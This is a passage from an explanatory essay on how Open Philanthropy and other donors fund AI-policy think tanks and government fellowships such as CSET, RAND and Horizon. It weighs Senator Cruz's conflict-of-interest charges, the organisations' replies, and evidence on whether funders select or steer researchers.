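Matheny joined the White House from CSET in March 2021 and used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, therefore paid for his work in government. But Georgetown remained his employer, and CSET, where he could return, relied on Open Philanthropy's money.

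### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays its fellows' salaries itself. Its fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, which supported a first class of 15 people in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the project and then turned it into a separate organisation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

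People who wanted to start in 2027 had to apply by 30 August 2026, according to Rutgers University. Horizon selects applicants using written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026).

According to Opportunity Desk, the 2026 class then trained part-time and mostly online from January to March, learning how the federal government works, how to write a policy memo and the debates in AI and biosecurity policy. After training, fellows choose which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a place. During the placement, Horizon pays a full-time salary and benefits for one or two years, and the host directs all the work. In 2023 most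 fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon had by one count placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The newspaper says the Intergovernmental Personnel Act also covers the congressional placements, but that looks doubtful because the regulation lists bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office and not members' offices.

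The host office pays nothing for a fellow, so a senator can add an AI specialist whom the office would never have hired from its own budget. The effect may also outlast the fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to encourage donations, reports more than 50 placements and says everyone who had finished a fellowship by then was still working in policy or public service.

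Some fellows have worked on subjects close to the funder's concerns. One at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls, and another, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks's office hosted a fellow in the period before Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, and did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Others did unrelated work, including one who helped run the government's free home COVID-19 test programme.

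### The charge of a conflict of interest

Ted Cruz made the broadest accusation in a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that large AI companies were shaping the Biden administration's policy "from the inside" to suit their anti-competitive agenda. He named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and cited press reports that both had paid for people to work in government. In his September letter to RAND, he listed ties to Anthropic and OpenAI and claimed that RAND had helped draft the 2023 order. The Examiner also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who similarly complained that, through Horizon, the AI industry was placing staff in Congress who might write the laws that govern it.

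Several of the connections are real. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip export controls that Buchanan had helped create. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board when Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND. Cruz also wrote that Matheny belonged to the trust that oversees Anthropic. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a year-old company announcement from September 2023, when RAND's possible influence on the order mattered most.

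Other parts of the charge are wrong or exaggerated. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, not from Anthropic or OpenAI. Open Philanthropy itself committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Cruz also described borrowed staff as free to the agencies, but the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan. The practice also extends far beyond AI policy, and the National Science Foundation alone had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 such positions.

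He had a better case on transparency. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, says agencies must keep copies of the agreements but no longer have to send them to OPM. Congress therefore can't look up who is on loan to which agency and who pays them. A public register would be a cheap way to provide that information.

The financial motive doesn't fit all the facts. Open Philanthropy's grant launched CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so it can't have been made to protect that investment. Some of the proposals would also have hurt Anthropic. Alstott wanted a power to hold back unsafe models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls in a similar way to make Anthropic take down two of its models. But large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small rivals, and chip controls handicap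 Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Cruz made a different accusation against GovAI. In a letter sent on 21 November 2024, according to FedScoop, he asked the Justice Department to look into whether it should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* says that GovAI operated mainly from Britain, lobbied officials in Washington and seemed to have helped shape a draft NIST guide on the misuse of AI, which cites GovAI several times. The citations are reasonable evidence that GovAI influenced the guide, but not that a foreign government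 directed the work, and GovAI's largest known funder is American.

### The replies

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the act to hire AI experts. He said his aim throughout his career had been to make sure that the United States led the world in AI and that the technology was safe. Following the rules answers an accusation of misconduct, but not Cruz's wider complaint that the rules let a small group of donors and their grantees supply so many of the government's advisers.

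According to RAND's *Research Integrity*, the organization checks the quality of its research, screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires disclosures from staff and names who paid for each published study. CSET keeps an internal register of its employees' outside interests, reviews it regularly and can remove people from a project. At GovAI, staff with a strong conflict must not take part in the decision or share their opinions on it. That rule was clearly relevant to GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, who chaired its advisory board while working for DeepMind.

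These procedures should catch a researcher who owns shares in a company under study, but they are less suited to detecting a donor's influence over which subjects a think tank studies. For example, RAND can accurately state that a gift paid for a report without saying who chose the question.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their opinions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation, which is good evidence that Horizon doesn't require fellows to hold particular views. But it recruits people to work on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and offers no similar help to a congressional office worried about rural hospitals, so its donors still help decide which subjects get extra staff.

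### Selection or steering

Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Examiner points out. The CSET grant is a clear example, because Open Philanthropy picked Matheny for views he already held. In explaining the grant, it described him as "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and said it thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for key roles in policy.

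Even if funding changes nobody's mind, a donor's choice of whom to fund can change the advice that officials hear. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers favour licensing AI models, the rest oppose it, and each writes one memo a year. A donor then funds ten researchers, eight of whom favour licensing, which lets each of the ten write five memos a year. They now produce 40 memos for licensing and 10 against, while the other 90 researchers produce 12 for and 78 against. The share of memos in favour rises from 20% to 37%.

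A funder steers a think tank if the think tank reaches different conclusions because of who is paying. The most useful evidence against steering is a finding the funder would not have expected or wanted. RAND's January 2024 experiment, which found no measurable benefit from chatbots in planning biological attacks, may be one such finding, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million three months later. CSET's work on chips may be another example. On its 2019 grant page for CSET, Open Philanthropy complained that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. CSET then became best known for showing how to keep China dependent on other countries' chips. That work is hard to explain as deference to the funder, although the funder's views may have changed by then.

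The timing also points to selection. Matheny asked senators to consider tracking computing hardware in March 2023, a month before the first gift to RAND. Open Philanthropy had said it would reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, but it made the $38.92 million grant five months after his departure, under his successor, Dewey Murdick. Murdick told The Hoya that the money gave CSET more freedom to find the most important problems.

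At the Senate hearing in September 2023, the proposals from RAND's Alstott were much closer to Muehlhauser's list than those from CSET's Murdick, even though RAND got only about 3% of its revenue from Open Philanthropy and CSET had received nearly all its early money from it. If money bought positions, the more dependent organisation should have followed the funder more closely. However, two witnesses are a tiny sample, and Alstott's own centre may have depended on the gifts far more than RAND as a whole did.

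Better evidence would have to come from records that think tanks and funders rarely publish. A list of every project a think tank started, including those it dropped, would show whether it tends to drop projects with unwelcome results. Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners' views later moved towards the funder's and the others' did not, that would suggest steering. Horizon's matching process allows a similar test. Most fellows get several offers, so some offices that want a fellow end up without one. Comparing these offices' later bills and letters with those of offices that got a fellow would give some idea of what the fellows changed.

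### Donors on the other side

Some opponents of stricter AI rules also have backers with a financial interest in the outcome. The Searchlight Institute, a new centre-left think tank in Washington, has pushed Democrats towards lighter regulation of AI and defended building data centres. In April 2026 Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* reported that Searchlight's board included Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor. Most of her family's multibillion-dollar fortune comes from her husband Tench Coxe's investments in Nvidia. Searchlight had not disclosed the connection, and the reporters found her name in its incorporation papers.

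The case against Searchlight uses the same reasoning as Cruz's case against RAND and has the same weakness, since nobody has shown that Coxe influenced Searchlight's position on AI. She may have joined because she already agreed with it. But the financial interest is more direct. Nvidia sells chips for data centres, so its shareholders gain when more data centres are built, while it is much less obvious how Anthropic's investors would profit from a power to block its models. A director also has formal authority over an organisation, which an outside donor lacks. Open Philanthropy published the size of its grants to CSET and RAND and its reasons for making them, which critics could check, whereas Searchlight's critics first had to find out who was on its board.
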